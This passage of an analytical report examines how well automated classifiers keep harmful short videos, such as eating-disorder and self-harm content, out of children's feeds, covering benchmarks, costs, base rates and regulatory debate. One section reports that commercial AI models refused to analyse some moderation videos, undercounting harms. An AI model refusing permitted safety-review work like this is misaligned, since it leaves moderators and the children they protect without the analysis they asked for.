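In practice, platforms achieve high precision on the videos they remove. Ye and colleagues cite a TikTok report for the European Union from the second half of 2025, in which the company said that 97.6% of its automated decisions were confirmed correct. In the first quarter of 2026, TikTok reinstated 8.8 million videos worldwide, or 4.8% of those it removed. TikTok (2026) presents a similar reinstatement rate for late 2025, fewer than 5% of removed videos, as data on the accuracy of its moderation.

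This is compatible with the calculation above, because TikTok sets a high threshold for automatic removal, which lets more harmful videos through. Neither the 97.6% nor the reinstatement figure includes those missed videos. The reinstatement figure probably also leaves out some wrong removals, since creators don't contest every one.

A two-stage system can ease the trade-off by using a router to select videos for a more accurate ranker, so that a larger share of the videos the ranker checks are harmful. If 500 of 100,000 uploads are harmful and the router passes on 2,500 videos, including 450 of the harmful ones, prevalence rises from 0.5% to 18%. A ranker with KuaiMod's error rates would then catch 381 harmful videos and flag 39 harmless ones, for a precision of 91%. The whole system would catch 76% of the harmful videos.

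This is optimistic, because it assumes that the ranker does as well on the router's selection as on ordinary videos. The harmless videos that get through a router are the ones that look like violations, so the ranker will wrongly flag a larger share of them than it would of harmless videos in a random sample. TikTok's best F1 of 61.3% suggests that the difference can be large. Even so, a cascade can reach useful precision where a single classifier would overwhelm the platform with false positives.

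### Newer and less selective tests

Academic researchers have tried to measure accuracy on videos they did not choose for being clear-cut. *MTikGuard System* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier meant to protect children on TikTok. It uses frames, speech and on-screen text to sort videos into four classes: safe, adult, harmful and suicide-related. It was 89.4% accurate on 790 test videos, divided almost equally among the classes, compared with 86.7% for a model that used only the frames.

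They then collected 775 more videos from trending hashtags and left the classes unbalanced, as they are on TikTok. They added most of the new videos to the training data and 119 to a validation set that already held 396 older ones. Accuracy on the validation set dropped from about 89% to 81%. Accuracy on the unchanged test set fell by only about one point, so the model had not become much worse at classifying older videos. If it still classified about 88% of the older validation videos correctly, it must have been right on only about 55% of the new ones. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it suggests that a classifier can do well on one collection of TikTok videos and badly on another.

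In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) tested four general-purpose models on videos that TikTok had shown to test accounts in France, Italy and Sweden. They randomly sampled 300 videos, 25 for each combination of country and account age, and two native speakers per country agreed on labels. They measured how well the models matched these labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 0.42.

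KuaiMod's results on its own test work out to a kappa of about 0.84. Most of the gap between this and Saffari and Pierri's results may come from training, because GPT-4o scores only about 0.47 on the Kuaishou videos. But the videos also matter. TikTok had already checked the ones Saffari and Pierri used, so many of the easiest violations were gone. People also disagree about what counts as harmful, which limits how closely any model can match a set of labels.

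In the audit, Gemini's kappa was 0.17 when it had only the caption and a transcript. Uploading the whole video raised it to 0.38, and eight frames plus the text raised it to 0.42 at about half the price. A filter that reads only words, like TikTok's keyword tool for users, uses only a small part of the evidence.

### Systems and models from 2026

Until recently, platforms trained a separate small model for each rule. When a rule changed, staff had to relabel thousands of videos and retrain the model. In ByteDance's UNIVID, Yang and colleagues replaced more than 1,000 of these models with one that writes a description of each video, focusing on details relevant to the company's rules. Other parts of the system use the description, or the model's internal representation of the video, to decide what to do.

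In simulated tests on production traffic, the share of views that went to missed violations fell from 0.255% to 0.146%. The "overkill rate", a measure of action against harmless videos, fell from 35.4% to 22.3%. Yang and colleagues don't define this rate, but it seems too high to be a share of all harmless videos and is presumably a share of the videos the system acts on. Moving a threshold can't reduce both kinds of error at once, so the model itself improved.

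The new system also adapts faster. For one trend involving dangerous behaviour in schools, Yang and colleagues trained a small add-on with fewer than 50 examples. Recall rose from 57% without UNIVID's representations to 87% with them, at a fixed precision of 65%. Fast adaptation matters for dangerous challenges, which can spread and disappear before a platform can label thousands of examples.

Violations that earlier systems missed are still hard to detect. UNIVID's main decision model caught 51% of them. Yang and colleagues then had the model retrieve the three most similar cases for each new video from a library of about 100,000 past violations. This raised the share caught to 54%, but overall precision fell from 85% to 78%.

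Current general-purpose models are good at identifying what is in a video but weaker at interpreting what it means. *HarmVideoBench* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,137 multiple-choice questions about 1,379 harmful videos, at three levels of difficulty. Models received twelve frames and a transcript of each video. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| | Visible or audible evidence | Message within the clip | Context outside the clip | Average |
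|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained annotators | 98.9 | 97.5 | 96.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 84.6 | 65.8 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.4 | 83.4 | 63.9 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.7 | 82.9 | 63.2 | 80.3 |

The questions about outside context cover cases such as a gesture that is hateful only in a particular community, or a stunt that looks safe but encourages viewers to copy it. A score of 66% is well above the 25% expected from guessing, but far below the human scores. Those human scores are somewhat inflated because the annotators knew the benchmark's rules. AI companies have released stronger models since this test, so the gap between models and people may have narrowed.

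Special training also helps here. Wu and colleagues adapted a small open model, with 8 billion parameters, to decide whether a question needs outside context and to look up related examples if it does. Its average score rose from 61.7% to 84.4%, above every frontier model they tested. However, its training used the same kind of question, and it scored 70.1% on questions that need outside context, still far below the annotators' score.

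Every video in HarmVideoBench is harmful, so the scores don't measure how often a model would flag a harmless one. *SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of this, because it reports results on AI-generated videos in seven categories, including "safe". It describes a two-stage classifier built on a model with only 2 billion parameters. The first stage checks the model's internal representation, which takes about 0.04 seconds. If confidence is below 90%, the model writes out its reasoning before deciding. SafeLens had an average accuracy of 76.7%, compared with 59.1% for GPT-5.4 and 58.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

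Part of this lead comes from SafeLens's training on a dataset with the same seven labels. A model that labels an abusive video violent gets no credit, even though it has correctly identified the video as harmful. For a feed, the results on safe videos are more important. SafeLens labelled 79.5% of them correctly and wrongly flagged the other fifth, while GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about one in eleven. If 1% of videos were harmful, fewer than 5% of SafeLens's flags would be right even if it caught every harmful video, compared with at most about 10% for GPT-5.4. SafeLens would therefore be the worse filter for an ordinary feed despite its higher average accuracy, at least at these settings.

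General-purpose models also sometimes refuse to analyse a video, a problem that platforms' own models can avoid. Saffari and Pierri recorded refusals for 1.1% of videos, and point out that these lead to an undercount of the most explicit harms. Yang and colleagues asked commercial models to describe videos, many of which broke the rules, and report refusals in 12.9% of cases.

### What computing costs prevent

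Yang and colleagues compared the running costs of UNIVID and two commercial models. They also measured how many of the rule-breaking events in a video appeared in each model's description of up to 150 words. The last column shows their prices multiplied by 400 million uploads a day, roughly TikTok's volume.

| Model | Violating events mentioned | Cost per million videos | Cost per day at TikTok's volume |
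|---|---|---|---|
| UNIVID | 54.3% | $180 | $72,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1% | $3,444 | $1.4 million |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | $4,830 | $1.9 million |

That is about $26 million a year for UNIVID and $500 million for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for nearly the same result. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge in this comparison, which may have favoured its own descriptions. The two commercial models are no longer new, and prices for a given level of ability tend to fall. But the companies' latest models usually cost more than small ones, and a platform that has a model reason at length about each video pays for the extra computing.

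The systems also differ widely in how much hardware they need. UNIVID handles 5.7 videos per second on one Nvidia H100 chip, so about 800 chips could keep up with TikTok's uploads if these arrived at a steady rate. Kuaishou runs KuaiMod on 48 cheaper graphics cards, which process about 600,000 videos a day. At TikTok's volume, KuaiMod would need around 32,000 of these cards. KuaiMod is much slower partly because it writes out a chain of reasoning for each video.

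Cost therefore no longer prevents a large platform from running a capable multimodal model on every upload, and ByteDance already does this. Running the largest models, or long reasoning, on every upload is still expensive, so platforms reserve the expensive check for a small selection. Wang and colleagues put the computing cost of TikTok's cascade at 1.5% of the cost of running its ranker on all traffic. The drawback is that later models, however good, cannot catch harmful videos that the cheap stage has already discarded.

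A platform could reduce those losses by running its best model on any video about to be recommended widely to teenagers, whether or not the router flagged it. Most uploads reach few people, so few would need this check. If 1% of TikTok's uploads did, checking them with a model as expensive as Gemini 2.5 Pro would cost about $14,000 a day. A company that can afford to check every upload with UNIVID could afford this too. The base-rate problem would remain, because most of those videos would be harmless, and the model would still have difficulty with context.

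## Why are some categories harder to filter than others?

Software recognises harm most easily when all the evidence is inside the video, and does much worse when the meaning depends on outside context, as the benchmark by Wu and colleagues showed. Categories differ in how much outside context they require. Roughly from easiest to hardest to filter, they are known illegal files, nudity, graphic violence, dangerous challenges, self-harm, eating disorders and body image, and bullying. The order of neighbouring categories is uncertain because researchers have tested them on different videos and with different measures.

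### From copied files to personal relationships

A platform can find a known illegal file without working out what it shows. Software turns each upload into a short code, called a digital fingerprint, and compares it with the fingerprints of child abuse images that specialists have already identified. A well-designed fingerprint changes little when someone resizes or compresses the file. The method can't find new material, but a lot of abuse material recirculates. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta sent more than 2.6 million reports of child exploitation to the American organisation responsible for handling them. Over 2 million of the reports concerned shared or re-shared photos and videos, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), though some of these may not have been known files.

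Filtering nudity requires a classifier because most of it is new. The evidence is mostly in the picture, but the rule may also depend on purpose. Under Ofcom's *Guidance on content harmful to children*, content is pornographic if it is reasonable to assume that someone made it solely or mainly for sexual arousal. Content showing fully clothed people can meet that test if they simulate sex and use pornographic language, while a nude picture with a clear medical or artistic purpose may not. Reviewers also apply such rules differently depending on their training. Meta's estimate of the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and the company attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflows.

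Graphic violence is as visible as explicit nudity. In TikTok's tests, models were more precise on shocking and graphic videos than on sexually suggestive ones, so violence may be easier to filter than sexual content short of explicit nudity. But the same violent footage can appear in a news report, a film or a video that celebrates an attack. The source can also matter when the footage is identical, because Britain's Online Safety Act exempts recognised news publishers' content from its child-safety duties, according to Ofcom.

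To recognise a dangerous challenge, a model has to estimate how likely viewers are to copy it. A professional stunt performer and a teenager issuing a dare may do the same thing on camera. Even after ByteDance adapted its UNIVID system to one trend in schools, about a third of the system's flags were wrong.

It is easier to recognise that a video is about self-harm than to judge how it treats the subject. Ofcom counts pictures of wounds without appropriate context as harmful to children, but not healed scars that happen to be visible in a video about something else. Someone may describe their own experience, but not in enough detail to instruct others. A video showing an ordinary object can also be harmful if people associate its soundtrack with self-harm.

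Bullying can depend on facts that appear nowhere in the video. "Nice outfit" under a dance clip may be a friend's compliment or the latest insult in a month of mockery. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* describes bullying as highly personal and harder to detect proactively than other violations, so the company also relies on users to report it. Meta put the prevalence of bullying on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. That estimate omits the cases that would be hardest to filter, because it includes only bullying that reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of context.

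Bullying does at least have a victim who can complain, whereas people who enjoy extreme dieting videos are unlikely to report them.

### Two videos with the same pictures

Imagine two videos captioned "my recovery". Each opens with a photograph of the creator when she was dangerously thin, then shows her today with a bowl of cereal. In the first, she talks about asking for help and names a charity. In the second, the old photograph stays on screen while a wistful song plays, and text gives her lowest weight and what she used to eat in a day.

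A model that looks only at individual frames would give the two videos similar scores, and a keyword filter would find the same caption on both. But Ofcom treats them differently. It expects platforms to keep genuine recovery information available to children, but warns that some recovery posts show emaciation in "before" and "after" images, list calories or weights, or describe behaviour in enough detail for viewers to copy it. The second video could therefore count as harmful even if its creator meant to help, because the law also covers unintentional encouragement.

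Pro-eating disorder videos are hard to filter because software has to interpret the picture, song and text together to recognize them. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an empty bowl. The picture means nothing by itself, but its meaning changes when the song is about wanting a perfect body and the on-screen text reads "breakfast". Some uploaders also deliberately disguise harmful content.

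A video can become a problem after it passes every check, because other users may post harmful advice in the comments. Harm also depends on the viewer. Shaveet and colleagues point out that the same exercise video can worsen one person's body image and leave another person unaffected.

*Tied In on TikTok* (Bickham, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well Google's Gemini distinguishes such videos. The researchers gave Gemini definitions of four kinds of video about eating disorders, without examples, and compared its choices with human labels on two sets of 200 videos. The table leaves out the fourth kind, social support, which Gemini identified poorly in both sets.

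| | Precision, first set | Recall, first set | Precision, second set | Recall, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes eating disorders | 93% | 83% | 67% | 100% |
| Recovery | 49% | 78% | 80% | 96% |
| Personal experiences | 74% | 63% | 94% | 78% |

In the first set, about half the videos that Gemini labelled as recovery belonged to another category. A platform that exempted recovery videos from its filter would have exempted those too. In the second set, a third of the videos that Gemini labelled as promoting eating disorders did not promote them. The percentages imply that this result rests on only about a dozen videos, so the true error rate could be quite different.

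### Where clinicians disagree

Muscle dysmorphia, or "bigorexia", is a preoccupation with not being muscular enough, and it mostly affects boys and men. Videos that encourage it often look like ordinary fitness advice. In *BigTokDetect* (Chu, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), 16 specialists, including clinical psychologists and social workers, labelled more than 2,200 TikTok videos. Two people labelled each video independently. The resulting dataset, BigTok, has five main categories: body, food, exercise, supplements and masculinity.

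Pairs of specialists at first agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 to 0.83 on the main category and 0.43 to 0.69 on the exact subcategory. After they discussed many of the disputed videos and labelled them again, agreement rose to 0.78 to 0.94 on the main category and 0.58 to 0.81 on the subcategory. Where they still disagreed, Chu and colleagues picked a label at random, so a model could be marked wrong for giving the same answer as one of the two experts.

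The specialists agreed less about how harmful a video was. Their ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 were within one point of each other for 69% of the videos. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores, was only 0.41. This matters because a platform needs to know both what a video is about and how harmful it is before deciding whether to restrict it.

The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, chose the right main category for 82.9% of the test videos. Random guessing among the six classes, one of which was for irrelevant videos, would have been right 17% of the time. A small open model that Chu and colleagues trained on BigTok did best on the subcategories, with 69.0%. Both models are from 2025, and current ones may do better. The table gives F1 scores for three general-purpose models that were given no examples or special training.

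| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplements | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Masculinity | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Food | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Exercise | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Body | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

All three models did best on supplements, where creators often mention steroids by name. They did worst on exercise and body image, where almost any gym video contains some of the same elements. A clip can show a workout, a bare torso and a diet, so a model that has to choose one category may pick the wrong one even when it recognises everything in the clip.

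BigTok doesn't test whether a model can tell harmful videos from harmless ones on the same subject, which is the distinction a filter for teenagers would need most. Its irrelevant videos came from general hashtags such as travel, or were judged by the specialists to be unrelated to bigorexia. During labelling, the specialists marked videos as relevant but not harmful 411 times, yet the final test has no such class. The 82.9% therefore measures how well a model identifies a video's subject, and gives little indication of how often it would flag a harmless workout.

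Chu and colleagues also asked the models to rate severity. The best model's ratings differed from the specialists' average by about 0.7 points. The researchers propose automating the explicit cases and sending ambiguous ones to people. This makes sense for steroids, but for body image, people would have to review many videos and would often disagree.

### Ordinary videos that harm through repetition

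Not all harmful videos contain something that a reviewer could object to. Xue, Nishimine and colleagues, in *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms*, analysed 4,492 short videos that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube recommended in spring 2023 to test accounts posing as 8- and 16-year-olds. They divide the harm into three kinds:

- explicit harm, from inappropriate content such as nudity or violence
- implicit harm, in which entertainment or advertising normalises something harmful, as in jokes about violence
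- unintended harm, from ordinary videos that make some viewers anxious or inadequate, such as mental health advice or tours of luxurious homes

This division shows why a filter for explicit material would miss so much. The 32 people who labelled the videos looked separately for content unsuitable for children under 13 and content likely to cause distress. Of the videos with usable captions that at least one person considered distressing, 17% were mainly about celebrities and influencers, 16% about luxury lifestyles and 12% about mental health.

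The number of videos counted as distressing depends heavily on how many people have to agree. Of 1,676 videos with usable captions, 833 counted because at least one person marked them as distressing. But the average distress score across the whole dataset was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most labels did not indicate distress. Requiring a majority would presumably have produced a much smaller category.

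Xue and colleagues found that unsafe videos were darker and less colourful on average, and suggest using this as one signal among several. This signal would probably help least with unintended harm, since there is no reason for a make-up tutorial or a mansion tour to be dark. They also say platforms should not remove such content altogether, because most adults can watch it without harm.

The main problem with body image content may be the number of videos. At a meeting of experts in September 2024, described in Ofcom's *Note from expert roundtable on ‘Body image content’*, the researcher Helen Sharpe said that the intensity of the message can be powerful even if an individual post is "quite reasonable". Britain's Online Safety Act covers cumulative harm, as Ofcom explains in an earlier consultation document.

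Meta has measured how much teenagers' exposure to what it calls "eating disorder adjacent content" varies. Its researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and then examined a sample of the posts Instagram had shown them over three months. According to Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025), this content included prominent displays of certain body parts, explicit judgements about body types, and content related to disordered eating or negative body image.

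Such posts made up 10.5% of what was seen by 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, and 3.3% of what the others saw. 段 reports these figures in a summary for a Chinese-language financial news site and notes that the posts didn't break Instagram's rules. The study doesn't establish that the posts caused the teenagers' unhappiness, since some of the teenagers may have looked for them.

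This kind of harm depends on the viewer and on what else they have watched, so a platform cannot handle it by labeling each video "harmful" or "harmless". Suppose the same fitness clip appears in two teenagers' feeds, one with three similar posts in every hundred and the other with ten. Labeling the clip harmful would take away a video that did the first teenager no damage, while labeling it harmless would leave the second teenager's feed unchanged. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because the clip is identical in both feeds. To limit repetition, a platform can still label the clip's subject and count how often similar clips appear.

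Existing classifiers may miss these posts. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens* reports that Meta's screening tools missed 98.5% of the "sensitive" content that Meta thought might be inappropriate for teenagers. The researchers didn't find this especially surprising, because Meta had designed the tools to catch violations of its rules and had only recently started building one for this material. The 98.5% reflects the difference between sensitive content and content that breaks the rules, and is not a general miss rate for Meta's classifiers.

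### Trends that outrun the rules

A classifier can also fall behind because the category changes. Someone has to write a new rule before the platform can retrain the classifier, and a new kind of video can spread widely in the meantime. *When Rules Fall Short*, a TikTok paper (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes AI-generated clips in which food turns into human-like figures that someone then eats. Viewers may find these disturbing, but the clips didn't fit any of the 19 types of disturbing content that TikTok had defined.

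In several past cases, staff took an average of 4.1 days to notice a new problem, 7.4 days to decide whether an existing rule covered it, and 14.3 days to update the rules. That adds up to 25.8 days, before anyone had labelled new videos or retrained a model. Yu and colleagues built an AI agent to speed up this work. It has four steps:

1. The agent discards videos that show no sign of a broad problem, such as clickbait or disturbing content.
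2. It discards videos that the existing rules already cover.
3. It groups the remaining videos, separating variants of known problems from entirely new ones.
4. It drafts a rule for each group, and people review the draft.

The agent reduced the total to 7.7 days, of which human review took 7.0. In a live test, Yu and colleagues compared a model trained under the old rules with one trained under the new rules. Videos with new kinds of clickbait fell from 0.0047% of views to 0.0040%, a drop of 14.9%, so most of the problem remained. The test covered only clickbait, which is probably easier to define than videos that harm people with eating disorders.

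Fixed rules are especially unreliable for eating disorder content because its references keep changing. Shaveet and colleagues describe how images of pop stars, which had little connection with the subject before, became common in such videos in the early 2020s. A platform can't block the images, because most fans use them innocently. Research is even slower to adapt than TikTok's rules, since a study can take more than one or two years from conception to publication. Shaveet and colleagues want to continuously update a shared dataset, with people in recovery explaining what current references mean and clinicians judging whether the videos promote an illness. They have built only a prototype so far.

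Filtering also depends on a company keeping its classifiers up to date. The Reuters journalist Horwitz reports that safety employees at Meta warned the company had failed to maintain its automated systems for detecting eating disorder and self-harm content. In that case at least, the difficulty of the category wasn't the only reason for poor detection.

### When filters catch harmless videos

When harmful and harmless videos look alike, a filter will also remove some harmless ones. This problem is especially serious for videos about recovery from eating disorders because there are so many of them. In Bickham and colleagues' collection of 43,040 TikTok videos about eating disorders, Gemini labelled 22,425 as recovery and only 1,247 as promoting eating disorders. If a filter wrongly flagged just 5% of the recovery videos, it would remove about 1,120, almost as many as the videos promoting eating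 disorders. Some of the viewers who lost access to recovery videos would be people the filter was supposed to help.

In 2017, YouTube acknowledged that Restricted Mode, its optional filter for mature content, had wrongly hidden some videos by LGBTQ creators. Chu and colleagues warn of a similar risk for health content, where detecting bigorexia could lead to censorship of legitimate fitness communities.

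Meta reports that over 90% of its removals on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram were correct in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*. Roughly one removal in ten was wrong. Meta also calculates that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted, but users post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. These figures cover all subjects together, so the error rate for a small subject, such as recovery, could be much higher.

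Appeals correct some of these errors, as TikTok's reinstatements show. But creators can contest only the restrictions they know about, and a video about a passing trend may have lost most of its audience by the time the platform restores it.

Narrower definitions can prevent mistakes. Meta eased its enforcement in January 2025 and later reported, in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), that it had since cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. Part of that drop may reflect fewer removals, since Engadget notes that Meta was taking down much less content overall. Violent content also became slightly more common on Facebook, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

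For eating disorders, a platform could restrict only instructions and open encouragement, which would spare many recovery videos. But it would leave unrestricted most of the posts in Meta's study, including those that made up a tenth of what the unhappiest teenagers saw.

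## Does the ability to steer a feed imply the ability to exclude a category?

Every classifier described so far misses some harmful videos. But people who expect platforms to keep those videos away from children rarely start from classifiers. They start from control: the company built the software that picks the videos, so it should be able to stop picking some of them. In steps, the argument is:

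1. In a personalised feed, software chooses the videos, and the child doesn't.
2. The company designs that software and can make it show more or less of a kind of content.
3. So when a harmful video appears in a child's feed, the company's design put it there.
4. A company that decides what its feed shows can also decide what the feed never shows.
5. So the company could keep every video in a harmful category out of children's feeds, and the ones that appear are there because it hasn't chosen to.

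The first three steps are mostly right. The fourth moves from steering to exclusion, and it needs a separate defence.

### Who makes the argument

Ofcom comes close to arguing that platforms can exclude harmful content from children's feeds because they can steer those feeds. In March 2026, the regulator wrote to the platforms most popular with children and demanded safer feeds, among other changes. In its account of the replies, *tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026), Ofcom writes that harmful recommendations come "by the design of the platform" and not by the child's choice. The "minimum necessary outcome" it sets for feeds is that children are not exposed to harmful content on them, which, read literally, means excluding that content. But Ofcom also describes the aim as reducing children's exposure and not amplifying risks, which a platform could achieve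 while still showing some harmful videos.

Ofcom made these demands before it knew how well the platforms' filters worked. In May 2026, it was still studying the companies' answers to its legally binding questions about detection and considering whether to use new powers to watch their systems run.

Campaigners put more weight on design than on filtering. Parallel Parliament's *Motion to Regret* (2025) records a House of Lords debate in October 2025 in which a speaker complained that Ofcom's codes for protecting children do not address features that put engagement before safety. The speaker added that the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up after the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, has no confidence that the Online Safety Act will prevent a repeat. Westminster Brief's *Protection of Children Codes of Practice* lists these features, which include endless scrolling, push notifications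 and algorithmic amplification. Much of this complaint holds even if the fourth step is false, because a company can turn off notifications without identifying what any video contains.

The people who shaped the Online Safety Act do not go as far as claiming that a platform able to steer a feed can also exclude a category from it. Several of them gave evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November 2026, in a session published as *The Online Safety Act* (2026). Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work influenced the Act, said that services are not neutral about content and that companies control their design, so it is legitimate to hold them responsible for it. Damian Collins, who chaired the committee that examined the draft law, said that it "did not require perfection". He was talking about illegal content, which he expected companies to look for, make hard to find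 and remove without waiting for complaints. Jeremy Wright, a former minister, suggested that children's exposure to harm might be flat because new harms keep appearing while protection improves.

Woods stops at the third step and doesn't need to go further. A company can be responsible for a harmful recommendation if it could have made such recommendations rarer, even if it couldn't have prevented them all.

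### What platforms and sceptics reply

TikTok and YouTube told Ofcom that their feeds are already safe for children. In its letter, YouTube says that it removes content it has identified as breaking its rules, so that this content "cannot be recommended", and concludes that harmful material is excluded. YouTube's defence repeats the critics' fourth step and has the same gap, because the platform can still recommend harmful videos that it has failed to identify.

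TikTok relies on removal figures, which leave out the violations it missed. Its policy director for northern Europe, Alistair Law, told a House of Commons committee that TikTok removed 99.3% of violating content in the third quarter of 2025 before any user reported it. He said 90% came down with no views and 98% with fewer than 1,000, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry* (2026).

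Even the videos that TikTok finds and removes can collect many views. If 2% of the 184 million videos it removed in early 2026 had reached 1,000 views before removal, that would be about 3.7 million videos with at least 3.7 billion views between them, counting adults and children worldwide. TikTok can therefore truthfully report that it catches nearly all of these videos early, even if many people have seen one.

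Other writers think no company could do what the full argument requires. In *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem*, Masnick (2019) argues that content moderation at scale is impossible to do well, though he doesn't try to prove it formally. He points out that if Facebook receives 350 million photos a day and judges 99.9% of them correctly, it still makes 350,000 mistakes a day. He also argues that there is often no correct judgement to make. When he and his colleagues asked a conference of moderation specialists to decide eight cases, the attendees weren't unanimous on any of them.

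An exchange in the Commons hearing shows how disagreement over the rules can keep a video up even after it has been found. George Freeman, an MP, complained that a fake video of him joining another party was still on YouTube. When asked whether it broke the rules, Google's representative, Zoe Darmé, said she would have to see the specific video. Finding this video didn't require a classifier, but to exclude a category, a company also has to decide what belongs in it.

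EFF, an American digital-rights group, predicts that companies won't succeed in moderating at scale if they care about protecting expression. That condition matters because a platform can catch every harmful video if it accepts blocking enough harmless ones. In the extreme case, it could show a child nothing. Masnick and EFF have a good case that a platform can't block everything harmful while leaving nearly everything else alone, but they haven't shown that it can't protect children by blocking a lot of harmless videos. Masnick says his argument is no reason for companies to do nothing.

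He also counts mistakes across all uploads, but a child sees only a tiny fraction of those uploads, so the number that matters for the child is how many mistakes reach the feed.

### Why exclusion is harder than steering

A platform can promote a category by finding only some of its videos. If one TikTok upload in a thousand were about extreme dieting, that would be around 400,000 videos a day. A classifier that found just a tenth of them would supply 40,000, enough to fill a 200-video daily feed 200 times over. Using the same classifier to exclude the category would leave the other 360,000 in place.

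An engagement-based ranker can promote a category without labels, so the company's software may be pushing dieting videos at a teenager even though the company has no list of which videos are about dieting. The company may therefore be unable to remove the category on request, even if Ofcom is right that the design caused the exposure.

Reducing a category is harder than promoting it, but a platform can still succeed while missing some videos. If it finds 70% of the category's videos and stops recommending them, it cuts exposure by roughly 70%, the reduction YouTube reported for borderline content. When the goal is exclusion, every miss is a failure, and the chance of a miss grows with each video watched.

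Platforms can exclude individual items they have already identified. Law told the Commons committee that TikTok takes videos out of its main feed while fact-checkers assess them, and keeps them out if the checkers can't reach a conclusion. X's representative, Wifredo Fernández, made a broader claim, saying the company was testing filters in the United States that would let people turn off politics "altogether". Supporters of the argument could fairly cite this as a company advertising the exclusion of a whole subject. But a politics filter can miss a few posts and still give people the quieter feed they wanted, whereas a few missed videos may be too many for a child at risk of self-harm.

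### How many harmful videos get through?

As an illustration, suppose a teenager watches 200 videos a day, or 1,400 a week, and 1% of the videos available to the feed are harmful. If the ranker is no more or less likely to show harmful videos than others, the teenager would see 14 of them a week without a filter.

With *p* for prevalence before filtering, *R* for recall and *F* for the false positive rate, as before, the share of harmful videos among those that remain is:

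*q* = *p*(1 − *R*) / [*p*(1 − *R*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)]

The top line is the harmful videos that the filter misses, and the bottom line is everything it lets through. Someone who watches *N* videos sees *Nq* harmful ones on average, and the chance of seeing at least one is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

A filter with 85% recall and a 2% false positive rate gives *q* = 0.0015 / (0.0015 + 0.9702), or about 0.15%. The table compares this moderate filter with a strict one.

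| | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful videos seen per week | Viewers who see at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 14 | Almost all |
| Moderate filter | 85% | 2% | 2.2 | 88% |
| Strict filter | 98% | 20% | 0.35 | 30% |

The moderate filter has roughly the error rates that Kuaishou's system achieved on its own test, which was probably easy. The strict filter's rates are assumptions. A platform can't count on reaching 98% recall just by flagging more videos, because GPT-4o flagged far more on the same test without catching more violations.

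The moderate filter succeeds at steering the feed, removing about 85% of exposures, but it does not exclude the category, because almost nine in ten viewers still see at least one harmful video each week. Under the strict filter, three in ten still do, or about 300,000 of every million teenagers each week.

To get that down to one viewer in a hundred with the same false positive rate, the filter would need a recall of 99.94%, meaning it could miss only about one in 1,760 harmful videos.

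The result also depends heavily on how common harmful videos are before filtering. If prevalence were 0.1% instead of 1%, the strict filter would let through about one harmful video per viewer every 29 weeks, and about 3% of viewers would see one in a given week. A platform can therefore come closer to excluding a rare category, provided its classifier recognises that category equally well.

A survey that asks whether people saw any harmful content can fail to show a large drop in how often they saw it. In late 2025, 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds told Ofcom that they had seen or heard some form of harmful content online in the previous four weeks. In the example, the strict filter removes more than 97% of exposures, yet about 76% of viewers would still see at least one harmful video over four weeks. With the moderate filter, almost everyone would.

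That isn't evidence that such an improvement took place. The survey also covers much more than feeds. When Ofcom asked the children about one particular instance, 35% said they had been scrolling on their feed. This was the most common route, but even a perfect feed filter would leave the others open.

### Why the videos don't arrive at random

The formula treats each video as an independent random draw from the same pool. This is unrealistic, partly because a classifier's errors are correlated. A classifier that doesn't recognise a new song or code word will probably miss most of the videos that use it. The recommender then sends those videos to the same people, because their viewing histories are similar.

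Suppose a tenth of viewers receive harmful videos at eight times the average rate, and the rest receive them at two-ninths of the average rate. With the moderate filter, the average is still 2.2 a week. The share of viewers who see at least one is 44%, compared with 88% if all viewers received them at the same rate. But the heavily exposed tenth see about 17 each a week, more than the average viewer would see with no filter.

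The ranker may also favour the videos that the filter missed, because borderline content tends to be both engaging and hard to classify. Let *A* be how many times as often the ranker shows a harmful video that got through the filter as it shows a harmless one. The formula becomes:

*q* = *Ap*(1 − *R*) / [*Ap*(1 − *R*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)]

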